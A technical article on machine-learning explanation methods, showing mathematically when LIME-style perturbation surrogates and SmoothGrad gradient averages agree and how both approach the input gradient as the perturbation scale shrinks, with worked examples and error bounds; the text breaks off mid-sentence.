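# When perturbation surrogates and gradient explanations agree: convergence as the sampling neighborhood shrinks

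## What the two kinds of explanation compute

Feature attribution methods explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model by assigning each input feature a number that represents its influence on the output. A gradient explanation computes these numbers by differentiating the model's output with respect to each feature at that input. A surrogate explanation computes them by randomly perturbing the input, recording the model's outputs, fitting a simple model (usually a linear one) to those outputs, and reporting its slopes. Gradient methods ordinarily need access to the model's internals, whereas surrogates need only its outputs. Both are therefore often used to explain the same decision, when one team has the model's code and another has only an interface to it.

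A gradient and a surrogate may well explain the same prediction differently. For one applicant to a credit model, the gradient might rank the debt ratio first and the surrogate the length of the credit history. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) cites earlier work reporting that practitioners faced with such a conflict fall back on rules of thumb such as personal preference. The paper attributes the conflict to methods approximating the model over different neighborhoods of the input and with different measures of error. The perturbation scale, written σ, is the standard deviation of the random perturbations, so it sets the size of the neighborhood. It may contribute to the difference because a gradient describes the model at a point, while a surrogate describes it over a region. This can be tested. For one family of surrogates, and for models that are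 smooth enough, the surrogate's slopes approach the gradient as σ goes to zero, so a difference that persists at very small σ must have some other source.

The parts of this result appeared in separate papers. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which remains the best-known surrogate method. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method of the same name, which averages gradients at randomly perturbed inputs to reduce visual noise in gradient maps of images. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) proved that SmoothGrad and a simplified LIME have the same expected value when both use the same Gaussian perturbations. Han and colleagues (2022) placed eight attribution methods in a common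 framework, local function approximation, and stated within it that SmoothGrad and the simplified LIME both tend to the plain gradient as the noise shrinks. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) included the same limit in its own generalization of LIME. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) still relies on the 2022 framework to account for disagreement between methods.

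### The input gradient and SmoothGrad

Let f be a model that turns d numerical features into one number, such as a price or the probability of a class, and let x be the input whose prediction needs explaining. The input gradient is the vector of partial derivatives at x:

$$\nabla f(x) = \left( \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}(x), \dots, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_d}(x) \right)$$

Entry j of the gradient is the rate at which the output changes per unit of feature j while the other features stay fixed. Feature rankings usually use the absolute values of the entries. The gradient involves no sampling and has no settings, but it depends on the units of the features and on which output one differentiates. For example, a probability and the score it is computed from have different gradients.

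A small function with two features will serve as the running example:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 0.5 \sin(4 x_1) + 1.5 \sin(x_2), \qquad x = (0, 0)$$

Its partial derivatives are 2 cos(4x₁) and 1.5 cos(x₂). At the origin both cosines equal 1, so the input gradient is (2, 1.5) and feature 1 ranks first. But feature 1 can move the output by at most 0.5 in either direction from its value at the origin, while feature 2 can move it by up to 1.5. Moving in the positive direction, the feature 1 term peaks at x₁ = π/8, or about 0.39, and then falls, while the feature 2 term keeps rising until x₂ = π/2, or about 1.57. Which feature matters more therefore depends on how far the inputs move from the origin, and the gradient ranks the features for an infinitesimal step.

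Smilkov and colleagues observed a much wilder version of this in an image classifier. They moved along a line segment so short that the images at its two ends looked identical to a person, and the model classified every image on the way correctly, but the partial derivatives for a single pixel changed a great deal. They conjectured that such fluctuations cause the speckle in gradient maps, and proposed to average them out. SmoothGrad takes n noisy copies of the input and averages their gradients:

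$$\mathrm{SG}_n(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Here each εᵢ is a vector of independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every feature. Replacing the average over n draws by the average over the whole Gaussian distribution gives the expected explanation, the one the method would return with unlimited samples:

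$$\mathrm{SG}_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[ \nabla f(x + \varepsilon) \right]$$

The 2017 paper's evidence for SmoothGrad is mostly visual. Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye because there was no ground truth to measure them against, and they left open whether noisy gradients cause the noise in the maps. Neither limitation affects the formula, which is an average of gradients.

### Local linear surrogates, LIME and C-LIME

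A local linear surrogate starts from perturbed inputs z₁, …, zₙ around x and the model's outputs at them. Least squares then picks the intercept b and the slopes w that make the following average as small as possible:

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ f(z_i) - b - w^\top (z_i - x) \right]^2$$

The slopes w are the explanation, and the intercept is usually omitted. The method doesn't use derivatives of f, so it works on a model that one can only query.

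If f is linear, with f(z) = aᵀz + c, then choosing w = a and b = f(x) makes every error zero. With enough varied samples, the fit therefore returns a, which is the input gradient, at any perturbation scale. SmoothGrad also returns a, since every gradient it averages equals a. So the perturbation scale can make these two methods differ from the input gradient only where the model has curvature, meaning its gradient changes with the input.

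LIME adds several components to this basic fit. Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation as the simple model g, out of a class G, that minimizes a weighted error plus a charge for complexity:

$$\underset{g \in G}{\arg\min} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_x(z_i) \left[ f(z_i) - g(z_i') \right]^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\left( -\frac{D(x, z)^2}{\nu^2} \right)$$

The weight π decreases as a sample's distance D from x grows, and the kernel width ν sets how fast it falls off. The term Ω penalizes complicated explanations. In the 2016 paper, it caps the number of features with a nonzero slope. The algorithm enforces this cap approximately by selecting K features with the Lasso (a regression that drives some slopes to exactly zero), then refitting those K by least squares. The penalty used in practice is usually milder. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) gives LIME's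 default as ridge regression, which penalizes the sum of squared slopes with strength λ and so pulls all of them toward zero.

The model f receives zᵢ, but the surrogate g receives zᵢ′, a simplified version of the same sample. For an image, zᵢ′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which patches remain and which are grayed out. For a table of numbers, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes how LIME's default implementation cuts each feature into four bins at the quartiles of the training data and records a one if the sample falls into the same bin as x. A slope then measures the effect of being in the same bin as x, so it no longer has the units of a derivative.

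Ribeiro and colleagues use σ for LIME's kernel width, while Smilkov and colleagues use it for the standard deviation of SmoothGrad's noise. Tan and colleagues give 0.25 as LIME's default σ for images. This kernel width changes how much each sample counts in the fit but doesn't move the samples, so setting SmoothGrad's σ to 0.25 would not give the two methods the same neighborhood.

C-LIME, short for Continuous LIME, is the simplified variant for which the link with gradients holds. Agarwal and colleagues draw the samples from a Gaussian centered on x and solve a plain least-squares problem:

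$$\underset{g \text{ linear}}{\arg\min} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ f(a_i) - g(a_i) \right]^2, \qquad a_i \sim \mathcal{N}(x, \sigma^2 I)$$

This is the local linear surrogate above with Gaussian perturbations. They list three differences from LIME:

- C-LIME has no distance weights. Every sample counts equally, because the Gaussian already places most samples near x.
- The surrogate must be a linear model, where LIME in principle also admits others, such as decision trees.
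- There is no penalty Ω.

The restriction to linear models matters little in this comparison, since the 2016 paper used sparse linear models in its own experiments. Dropping the penalty matters more to users, who generally get a nonzero slope for every feature instead of a short list. Agarwal and colleagues note that default LIME also discretizes the features before the fit, and that their definition of LIME leaves this step out. Their three points therefore distinguish C-LIME from a version of LIME that already works on raw features, and discretization is an additional difference for anyone who runs the software with its default settings. Garreau and von Luxburg regard discretization as the consequential step, because with it "we lose the obvious link with the gradient of the function".

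### More samples and smaller perturbations

SmoothGrad and C-LIME share two settings, the number of samples n and the perturbation scale σ. As n grows at a fixed σ, runs with different random seeds converge to the expected explanation for that σ. Lowering σ changes the expected explanation itself and, under suitable conditions, moves it toward the input gradient.

In the running example at σ = 0.5, many perturbations carry x₁ past the peak at 0.39, so the fit covers regions where the first term rises and regions where it falls. These slopes largely cancel, and the expected explanation from both methods is about (0.27, 1.32), which ranks feature 2 first. Increasing the number of samples from a hundred to a million makes a run reproduce that ranking more reliably, but recovering the gradient (2, 1.5) requires a smaller σ.

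The literature uses "converge" for both limits, which probably causes much of the confusion. Agarwal and colleagues write that SmoothGrad and C-LIME converge to the same explanation as n grows, while Han and colleagues write that SmoothGrad converges to "Vanilla Gradients", their name for the input gradient, as σ shrinks. In the 2021 tests by Agarwal and colleagues, the average distance between the SmoothGrad and C-LIME explanations of small neural networks fell as n rose and was close to zero by 100 perturbations. Those tests used σ = 1 on real-world features rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, so a typical perturbation was as large as the spread of the data. The results are good evidence that the two methods agree with each other at that scale, but they don't show how far either was from the input gradient. Han and colleagues made that comparison in 2022, and on a neural network that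 predicts life expectancy the SmoothGrad-type explanations did approach the input gradient.

The number of samples n and the noise scale σ interact. Agarwal and colleagues also varied the noise on their bankruptcy data, with variances of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and found that SmoothGrad and C-LIME needed fewer samples to agree when the variance was smaller. We would expect this of a smooth model, because its gradient varies less over a smaller region, so fewer samples are needed to estimate the average. A smaller σ can make an explanation look more stable from run to run and also bring it closer to the gradient, so a user who changes n and σ together cannot tell which change had which effect.

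People who use SmoothGrad on images generally don't want the small-σ limit. Zero noise gives the raw gradient map, which the method was meant to improve on. In the 2017 paper, Smilkov and colleagues preferred noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values and saw little visible change beyond 50 samples. Practice has changed little since. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), which smooths maps of how the pixels of a training image influence a prediction, sets σ at 5% to 20% of the input range and n at about 50. At these settings, a SmoothGrad map estimates the average gradient over a fairly wide region. The appropriate surrogate for comparison samples the same region, and a gap between the map and the raw gradient does not indicate an error in either computation.

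## Matching the sampling distribution so that both methods estimate the same thing

In the running example, SmoothGrad and C-LIME had the same expected explanation at σ = 0.5. Theorem 1 of Agarwal and colleagues accounts for this. Suppose both methods draw their perturbed inputs a from the same Gaussian distribution N(x, Σ), with mean x and an invertible covariance matrix Σ. Then

$$\mathrm{SG}_\Sigma(x) = \text{C-LIME}_\Sigma(x) = \Sigma^{-1}\, \mathrm{cov}(a, f(a))$$

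Entry j of the vector cov(a, f(a)) is the covariance between feature j of the perturbed input and the model's output. If the noise is independent across features with the same σ, then Σ = σ²I and entry j of the explanation is cov(aⱼ, f(a))/σ², which is the slope from regressing the output on feature j alone.

When the perturbations of different features are correlated, multiplying by Σ⁻¹ corrects for the correlation. Suppose a model returns its first feature and ignores its second, and both are perturbed with variance 1 and correlation 0.8. The output then has covariance 1 with feature 1 and 0.8 with feature 2, because feature 2 tends to move with feature 1. Multiplying (1, 0.8) by Σ⁻¹ gives (1, 0), which is the correct gradient.

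The proof derives the formula once for each method. Only the SmoothGrad half needs the Gaussian.

### The surrogate's slopes

Write each perturbed input as a = x + ε, where the noise ε has mean zero and covariance Σ. With unlimited samples, C-LIME chooses the intercept b and the slopes w that minimize the expected squared error:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[ \left( f(a) - b - w^\top \varepsilon \right)^2 \right]$$

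Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives

$$\mathbb{E}[f(a)] - b - w^\top \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon] = 0$$

The noise has mean zero, so b = E[f(a)]. The intercept is the average output over the neighborhood, which generally differs from f(x). Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon f(a)] - b\, \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon] - \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon \varepsilon^\top]\, w = 0$$

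The middle term vanishes for the same reason. E[εεᵀ] is the covariance matrix Σ, and E[ε f(a)] equals cov(a, f(a)) because ε is the deviation of a from its mean. Therefore

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\, \mathrm{cov}(a, f(a))$$

The squared error is a convex function of b and w, and Σ is invertible, so this solution is the only minimum.

The formula holds for uniform noise, two-valued noise, and models with jumps, provided the variances are finite, because the argument doesn't use the shape of the noise distribution or derivatives of f. The shape still affects the value of the covariance, which is why a surrogate with uniform noise differs from one with Gaussian noise.

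### Averaged gradients and Stein's lemma

For SmoothGrad, the task is to rewrite an average of gradients as a covariance of outputs. Stein's lemma does this. In one dimension, let φ be the density of Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ:

$$\varphi(t) = \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-t^2/(2\sigma^2)}, \qquad \varphi'(t) = -\frac{t}{\sigma^2}\, \varphi(t)$$

The second equation is the special property of the Gaussian: differentiating its density has the same effect as multiplying it by −t/σ². Integration by parts moves the derivative from f to φ:

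$$\mathbb{E}[f'(x+\varepsilon)] = \int f'(x+t)\, \varphi(t)\, dt = \Big[ f(x+t)\, \varphi(t) \Big]_{-\infty}^{\infty} - \int f(x+t)\, \varphi'(t)\, dt$$

The bracket is zero unless f grows extremely fast, because φ falls off faster than any polynomial rises. Substituting for φ′ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[f'(x+\varepsilon)] = \frac{1}{\sigma^2} \int t\, f(x+t)\, \varphi(t)\, dt = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon f(x+\varepsilon)]}{\sigma^2}$$

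The right-hand side is the covariance of the noise and the output, divided by the variance of the noise. This is C-LIME's slope.

With several features, the multivariate form of the lemma is

$$\mathrm{cov}(a, f(a)) = \Sigma\, \mathbb{E}[\nabla f(a)]$$

If the noise is independent across features, we can apply the one-dimensional lemma to each feature while holding the others fixed, then average over the others. For correlated noise, we write ε = Lu, where u is a vector of independent standard Gaussians and LLᵀ = Σ. The function g(u) = f(x + Lu) has gradient Lᵀ∇f(a), so the independent case gives E[u f(a)] = LᵀE[∇f(a)]. Multiplying both sides by L gives the general form, and multiplying that by Σ⁻¹ completes the proof.

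Agarwal and colleagues state the lemma for functions whose partial derivatives exist almost everywhere and have a finite expected size. This condition is too weak. Step functions satisfy it, but the equality fails for them because integration by parts requires a function without jumps.

We can check this on the running example. For Gaussian noise, the average of cos(4ε₁) is exp(−8σ²), which is 0.135 at σ = 0.5, so SmoothGrad's first entry is 2 × 0.135 = 0.27. The surrogate's first coefficient is the covariance between ε₁ and the output, 0.0677, divided by the variance of ε₁, 0.25, which is also 0.27.

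### Sampling from other distributions

Suppose now that both methods use the same noise distribution but that it isn't Gaussian. In one dimension, let the noise have density p, mean zero and variance s². The surrogate's half of the proof still applies, so its slope is

$$w = \frac{1}{s^2} \int t\, p(t)\, f(x+t)\, dt$$

To compare this with an average of gradients, define a new function

$$q(t) = \frac{1}{s^2} \int_t^\infty u\, p(u)\, du$$

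Its derivative is −t p(t)/s², so integrating by parts turns the slope into

$$w = \int q(t)\, f'(x+t)\, dt$$

The function q is never negative and its integral is 1, so the surrogate's slope is still a weighted average of gradients, but with weights q, whereas the averaged gradient uses weights p. *Fundamentals of Stein's method* (2011), a survey of the probability theory that grew out of the lemma, calls q the zero-bias distribution of p. The two explanations have the same expected value for every smooth model only if q = p. That requires p′(t) = −t p(t)/s², which only a Gaussian density satisfies. For a particular model, the two can also coincide under non-Gaussian noise, as they do when the model is linear.

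For uniform noise on [−h, h], the density is 1/(2h) and the variance is h²/3. The integral gives

$$q(t) = \frac{3}{h^2} \int_t^h \frac{u}{2h}\, du = \frac{3\,(h^2 - t^2)}{4h^3}$$

These weights are proportional to h² − t². They are largest at x, where they are 1.5 times the uniform density, and fall to zero at the ends of the interval.

Take f(t) = sin(t) at 0 with h = 1. The true gradient is cos(0) = 1. The averaged gradient is

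$$\frac{1}{2} \int_{-1}^{1} \cos(t)\, dt = \sin(1) \approx 0.841$$

The surrogate's slope is

$$\frac{3}{2} \int_{-1}^{1} t \sin(t)\, dt = 3\,(\sin 1 - \cos 1) \approx 0.904$$

Both methods drew from the same interval with the same distribution, and both calculations are exact, so more samples would not remove the difference of 0.063. The difference arises because averaging the gradient over the interval gives (f(h) − f(−h))/(2h), which depends only on the outputs at the two ends, while least squares uses every output in the interval and weights each one in proportion to its distance from the center.

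The surrogate is closer to the true gradient in this example, but surrogates are not always closer. The table shows the same calculation for four noise distributions, all with variance 1/3. The Laplace distribution, a symmetric double exponential, has heavier tails than the Gaussian.

| Noise distribution | Averaged gradient | Surrogate slope | Variance of q relative to p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally likely points, ±0.577 | 0.838 | 0.945 | 1/3 |
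| Uniform on [−1, 1] | 0.841 | 0.904 | 3/5 |
| Gaussian | 0.846 | 0.846 | 1 |
| Laplace | 0.857 | 0.735 | 2 |

The averaged gradients barely differ across the rows, but the surrogate's slope falls steadily as the tails get heavier. The last column shows why. *Stein's method and the zero bias transformation* gives a formula for the moments of q, which implies that the variance of q is E[ε⁴]/(3s²) for symmetric noise. Large perturbations contribute most to E[ε⁴], so the surrogate averages gradients over a wider region than SmoothGrad does when the tails are heavy, and over a narrower one when they are light. For Laplace noise, the variance of q is twice that of the noise.

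Skewed noise causes a further mismatch because it shifts the center of the region over which the surrogate averages gradients. By the same formula, the mean of q is E[ε³]/(2s²), which is zero for symmetric noise. For exponential noise shifted to have mean zero, it equals one standard deviation, so the surrogate averages gradients around a point that far from x, even though the samples themselves average to x.

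When there are several features and the noise is independent but non-Gaussian, the slope for feature j is an average of the partial derivative with respect to that feature, with the noise in feature j drawn from q and the noise in the other features drawn from p. Each slope therefore averages over a slightly different neighborhood, so no single set of noisy gradients matches them all. With Gaussian noise, q and p are the same, so one set is enough.

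*Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) treats SmoothGrad as the Gaussian case of a general smoothing formula and proposes four non-Gaussian kernels, which it names Poisson, hyperbolic, sigmoid and rectangular. The rectangular kernel is the uniform distribution. The Poisson kernel is the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that its variance is infinite. Averaging gradients under it works well enough when the gradients are bounded. A least-squares surrogate with the same noise fails if the model's output is bounded, as a probability is. Its slopes shrink toward zero as the number of samples grows, because a few enormous perturbations dominate the fit and the output can't grow in proportion to them.

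### The Lanczos derivative

The uniform case is much older than machine-learning explanations. In a book of 1956, the applied mathematician Cornelius Lanczos used least squares to differentiate functions known only through measured values. Washburn, in *The Lanczos Derivative*, works through his argument from five equally spaced measurements y₋₂, …, y₂. Fitting a parabola to them by least squares gives the slope at the middle point as

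$$\frac{-2y_{-2} - y_{-1} + y_1 + 2y_2}{10}$$

for a spacing of 1. The parabola's constant and quadratic coefficients cancel out of this equation, because the points lie symmetrically around the middle, so a straight line would have the same slope. Letting the measurements become dense in [x − h, x + h] turns the sums into integrals, and Lanczos defined his derivative as the limit of the result for small h:

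$$f'_L(x) = \lim_{h \to 0} \frac{3}{2h^3} \int_{-h}^{h} t\, f(x+t)\, dt$$

Before the limit is taken, this expression equals the expected slope of a local linear surrogate with uniform noise on [−h, h]. Washburn also derives its leading error, h²/10 times the third derivative of f. For the sine at 0 with h = 1, this approximation gives a slope of 0.9, close to the exact 0.904.

Gordon (2009), in *A Least Squares Approach to Differentiation*, uses lines of best fit instead of secant lines and obtains the same derivative. Burch and Fishback (2006), in *Orthogonal Polynomials and Regression-Based Symmetric Derivatives*, connect the discrete and continuous versions by letting the number of regression points tend to infinity. In the sine example, five evenly spaced points from −1 to 1 give a slope of 0.865, twenty-one points give 0.895, and the limit is 0.904. A surrogate that queries the model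 on a coarse grid therefore estimates a slightly different slope from one that samples the interval at random.

The formula predates Lanczos. Diekema and Koornwinder (2011), in *Differentiation by integration using orthogonal polynomials, a survey*, trace it to a 1938 paper by Cioranescu, who also carried out the integration by parts that leads to the weights h² − t². It reappeared in a 1953 paper by Haslam-Jones, in Lanczos's book, and, in discrete form, in Savitzky and Golay's 1964 work on spectroscopy. None of these later authors cited the earlier ones, and Agarwal and colleagues don't cite this literature either.

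The survey by Diekema and Koornwinder also gives one formula that covers both the uniform and the Gaussian case. They show that, for a group of standard distributions, the least-squares slope is an average of the derivative, weighted by the sampling density times a polynomial of degree at most two. For uniform noise on [−1, 1], the polynomial is 1 − t², which gives the weights found above. For Gaussian noise, it is a constant, so the weights are the density itself, as in Stein's lemma.

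### What to match before comparing two explanations

Theorem 1 compares two methods that share a center, a covariance matrix, a Gaussian distribution and a model output. In practice, any of these can differ even when the code is correct.

Both methods should center their sampling distribution on the input being explained. In the running example at σ = 0.5, moving only the surrogate's center from x₁ = 0 to x₁ = 0.5 changes its first slope from 0.27 to −0.11. A sampler that draws around the average of the training data can cause a similar shift, in which case the surrogate correctly describes a different neighborhood.

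SmoothGrad's noise and the surrogate's perturbations must have the same covariance matrix, measured in the same units. In the running example, SmoothGrad with σ = 0.1 would have an expected explanation of about (1.85, 1.49), which ranks feature 1 first, while a surrogate with σ = 0.5 would rank feature 2 first. This mismatch can easily arise when one team adds noise to the raw features and the other to standardized ones. If a feature has a standard deviation of 20 in the training data, noise of 0.5 on the standardized feature is noise of 10 on the raw scale, and a slope per standardized unit must be divided by 20 before it is compared with a raw gradient. If the surrogate's perturbations are correlated across features, SmoothGrad's noise must have the same correlations.

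The simplest choice is Gaussian noise for both methods. Clipping the perturbed inputs to a permitted range, such as valid pixel values, makes the noise non-Gaussian. The effect is large for features near the edge of the range. A pixel already at its maximum can only be perturbed downward, so its noise is also skewed. The theorem still doesn't apply if both methods use the same clipping. If the surrogate's noise has to stay uniform, one can change the gradient average to match. The median of three independent uniform draws from [−h, h] has exactly the density q derived above, so the surrogate's expected slope for feature j equals the average of partial derivative j when feature j is perturbed by such a median and the other features are perturbed uniformly.

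Finally, both methods must explain the same output. For a classifier, one team may differentiate the score of a class while the other queries its probability, and the resulting explanations can disagree even in sign. Suppose a two-class model applies a softmax to its scores to get probabilities, and raising a feature by one unit adds 1 to the score of class A and 3 to the score of class B. The gradient with respect to that feature is then positive for class A's score but negative for its probability.

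Averaging over a neighborhood can make the choice of output matter even when the outputs' gradients at the point being explained rank the features identically. Suppose a model predicts a price whose logarithm is x₁ + 0.9x₂ + 0.5x₂². At the origin, the price and its logarithm both have the gradient (1, 0.9). With Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5, SmoothGrad and C-LIME both return (1, 0.9) for the logarithm but about (1.50, 1.80) for the price, which reverses the ranking. The gradient of the price equals the price times the gradient of its logarithm. At a single point, this factor is the same for both features. Over a neighborhood, the factor is largest where x₂ is large, which is also where the price is most sensitive to x₂. Two teams can therefore use identical noise and still rank the features differently if one explains the price and the other explains its logarithm.

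## Predicting the gap from the gradient at a given perturbation scale

With matched Gaussian noise, SmoothGrad and C-LIME share one expected explanation, but it usually differs from the input gradient. The difference is the smoothing gap:

$$\mathrm{gap}_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}[\nabla f(x+\varepsilon)] - \nabla f(x), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Anyone comparing a surrogate with a plain gradient needs to know how large a gap to expect, because only a larger disagreement points to another cause. For a smooth model and a small σ, a Taylor expansion predicts the gap well.

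### Expanding the averaged gradient

Suppose that f has continuous, bounded derivatives up to the fifth order. Entry j of the gradient at a perturbed input is then

$$\partial_j f(x+\varepsilon) = \partial_j f(x) + \sum_k \partial_j \partial_k f(x)\, \varepsilon_k + \frac{1}{2} \sum_{k,l} \partial_j \partial_k \partial_l f(x)\, \varepsilon_k \varepsilon_l + \dots$$

We take the expectation term by term. The second term vanishes because the noise has mean zero. In the third, E[εₖεₗ] equals σ² when k = l and zero otherwise, so only the terms with k = l survive. The next term contains products of three noise values, which also average to zero, and the one after that is of order σ⁴. This leaves

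$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla f(x+\varepsilon)] = \nabla f(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\, \nabla(\Delta f)(x) + O(\sigma^4), \qquad \Delta f = \sum_k \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_k^2}$$

Here Δf is the Laplacian, the sum of the diagonal entries of the Hessian H (the matrix of second derivatives). It measures the model's total curvature along the feature axes. The gap for feature j depends on how fast this total changes with feature j. If the noise has a general covariance matrix Σ, the correction becomes half the gradient of the trace of ΣH.

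Because the total includes curvature along every axis, noise in one feature can distort the slope of another. For example, if f = x₁x₂², the partial derivative for feature 1 is x₂², which is zero at the origin but averages σ² over the neighborhood around it. The surrogate therefore gives feature 1 a positive slope because of the noise in feature 2.

The expansion also gives a rate. At small scales, halving σ cuts the gap to about a quarter. This makes it possible to estimate the gap without third derivatives, which are awkward to compute for a large model and unavailable to someone who can only query it. Let e(σ) be the expected explanation at scale σ. Its gap is roughly cσ² for some vector c, and the gap of e(σ/2) is roughly cσ²/4, so the two explanations differ by three quarters of the gap at σ. Hence

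$$\mathrm{gap}_\sigma \approx \frac{4}{3}\left[ e(\sigma) - e(\sigma/2) \right]$$

In the running example, the expected slopes for feature 1 are 1.452 at σ = 0.2 and 1.846 at σ = 0.1. The formula gives an estimated gap of −0.525 at σ = 0.2, and the true gap is −0.548. Both runs need enough samples to keep the random error in each slope well below the difference between the two slopes.

### Bounds for any scale

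A weaker assumption gives a bound that holds at every σ. Suppose the gradient is L-Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most L per unit of distance. Then

$$\| \mathrm{gap}_\sigma(x) \| \le \mathbb{E}\| \nabla f(x+\varepsilon) - \nabla f(x) \| \le L\, \mathbb{E}\|\varepsilon\| \le L \sigma \sqrt{d}$$

The first step moves the norm inside the expectation, the second uses the definition of L, and the third holds because E‖ε‖² = σ²d.

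Research on derivative-free optimization uses the same bound because its algorithms also estimate gradients from outputs at random perturbations. *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization* (2019) gives this bound and a second one, dMσ², for functions whose Hessian changes by at most M per unit of distance. It also adds τ√d/σ to the bound when each output may be wrong by up to τ, so rounding does more harm as σ shrinks.

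*GRZO* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning language models with such estimates, halves the second bound to Mσ²d/2. The proof subtracts the linear term Hε, which averages to zero, before taking norms. The remainder has length at most M‖ε‖²/2.

*EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) reaches the same σ² rate using only outputs. It subtracts the output at x − ε from the output at x + ε, which cancels the quadratic terms. The argument relies on the symmetry and covariance of the noise, so it also covers surrogates with symmetric non-Gaussian noise. However, its constant is worse, growing roughly with d² rather than with d as in *GRZO*.

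### The running example across scales

For the running example, the expected explanation has an exact formula:

$$\mathrm{SG}_\sigma(0,0) = \left( 2 e^{-8\sigma^2},\; 1.5\, e^{-\sigma^2/2} \right)$$

The Laplacian is −8 sin(4x₁) − 1.5 sin(x₂), and its gradient at the origin is (−32, −1.5), so the Taylor estimate is (2 − 16σ², 1.5 − 0.75σ²). The Hessian's entries never exceed 8 in absolute value and change by at most 32 per unit of distance, so L = 8 and M = 32. The last three columns of the table compare the length of the gap vector with the two bounds.

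| σ | Exact explanation | Taylor estimate | Length of exact gap | Bound Lσ√d | Bound Mσ²d/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | (1.96, 1.50) | (1.96, 1.50) | 0.04 | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | (1.85, 1.49) | (1.84, 1.49) | 0.15 | 1.13 | 0.32 |
| 0.2 | (1.45, 1.47) | (1.36, 1.47) | 0.55 | 2.26 | 1.28 |
| 0.5 | (0.27, 1.32) | (−2.00, 1.31) | 1.74 | 5.66 | 8.00 |

The ranking reverses where the two entries are equal, at σ² = ln(4/3)/7.5, or σ ≈ 0.196. The Taylor estimate of 0.181 is close. At σ = 0.5, the Taylor estimate is useless for feature 1, giving a slope of −2 when the true value is 0.27, but it still works for feature 2, whose term changes more slowly. So the same σ can be small enough for the estimate to work for one feature but too large for another, even when both have the same units.

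The Lipschitz bound is correct throughout but loose, at about seven times the gap when σ = 0.1, because it allows for a gradient that changes as fast as possible in every direction from x. It also grows when features are added that have no influence. Adding 98 features that the model ignores would raise the bound at σ = 0.1 from 1.13 to 8, while the gap would stay at 0.15. The gap must therefore be small whenever the bound is, but a large bound is no evidence of a large gap.

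For some functions, the gap shrinks only in proportion to σ. Let f(t) = Lt|t|/2, whose derivative is L|t|. At t = 0 the gradient is zero, but its average over the noise is Lσ√(2/π), about 0.80Lσ. The second derivative jumps from −L to L at the point being explained, so the third derivative that the Taylor estimate needs doesn't exist there.

### The 2022 limit theorem and experiment

Han and colleagues proved the limit differently, as part of their Theorem 1. As σ shrinks, the Gaussian density narrows around x while its total weight stays 1, so it approaches a Dirac delta at x. Averaging a function against this delta gives the function's value at x, so the average of the gradients tends to the gradient at x.

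The proof assumes that the gradient is zero outside some bounded region, which excludes even a linear model, whose gradient is the same nonzero vector everywhere. It is enough for the gradient to be continuous at x and bounded. If we write the noise as σu, with u a standard Gaussian vector, then for each fixed u the gradient at x + σu tends to the gradient at x as σ shrinks to zero, and boundedness lets us exchange the limit and the average. Neither version of the argument shows how fast the average converges.

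The accompanying experiment used two datasets. The World Health Organization (WHO) dataset had 20 features for predicting life expectancy, and HELOC had 24 features for predicting whether applicants for home equity credit would keep up with payments. On each dataset, Han and colleagues trained a regression model (linear for WHO, logistic for HELOC) and three neural networks with three, five or eight hidden layers of eight units each. They explained predictions for 100 randomly chosen test points, using 1,000 perturbations per explanation. As σ fell, the SmoothGrad explanations approached the plain gradients on both datasets.

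Linear and logistic regression are useful as controls. Linear regression has no smoothing gap at any scale. Logistic regression has one, but it only changes the length of the explanation. The model's output has the form g(wᵀx), so every gradient is a multiple of w, and so is any average of these gradients. The ranking of the features is therefore the same at every σ, and the cosine distance between the explanations, which doesn't depend on their length, is zero.

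The neural networks are the real test, and they behaved as the theorem predicts. But the explanations in this comparison came from matching gradients, so the experiment tested whether averaged gradients approach the gradient, not whether slopes fitted to queried outputs do. For Gaussian noise, the theorem of Agarwal and colleagues implies that the slopes do too. The experiment also reported distances without fitting a rate. The WHO networks used the smooth tanh activation, so the σ² rate should appear there, and anyone repeating the experiment could check whether halving σ cuts the distance to a quarter. The HELOC networks used ReLU, which has a kink, so the expansion does not cover them.

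### Constant curvature cancels

Curvature is necessary for a gap but not sufficient. People often attribute the gap to curvature, and the usual advice follows from that. *Green LIME* (2025), for example, recommends a small kernel width when the model's decision surface is highly non-linear.

Consider any quadratic model, f(z) = ½zᵀHz + bᵀz. Its gradient at a perturbed input is

$$\nabla f(x+\varepsilon) = \nabla f(x) + H\varepsilon$$

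The last term averages to zero, so the expected explanation equals the input gradient at every σ, however large H is. The slopes are too steep on one side of x and too shallow by the same amount on the other, so symmetric sampling cancels the errors.

The running example shows how badly curvature at the input can mislead. If we move x₁ away from zero, the curvature and the smoothing gap for feature 1 become

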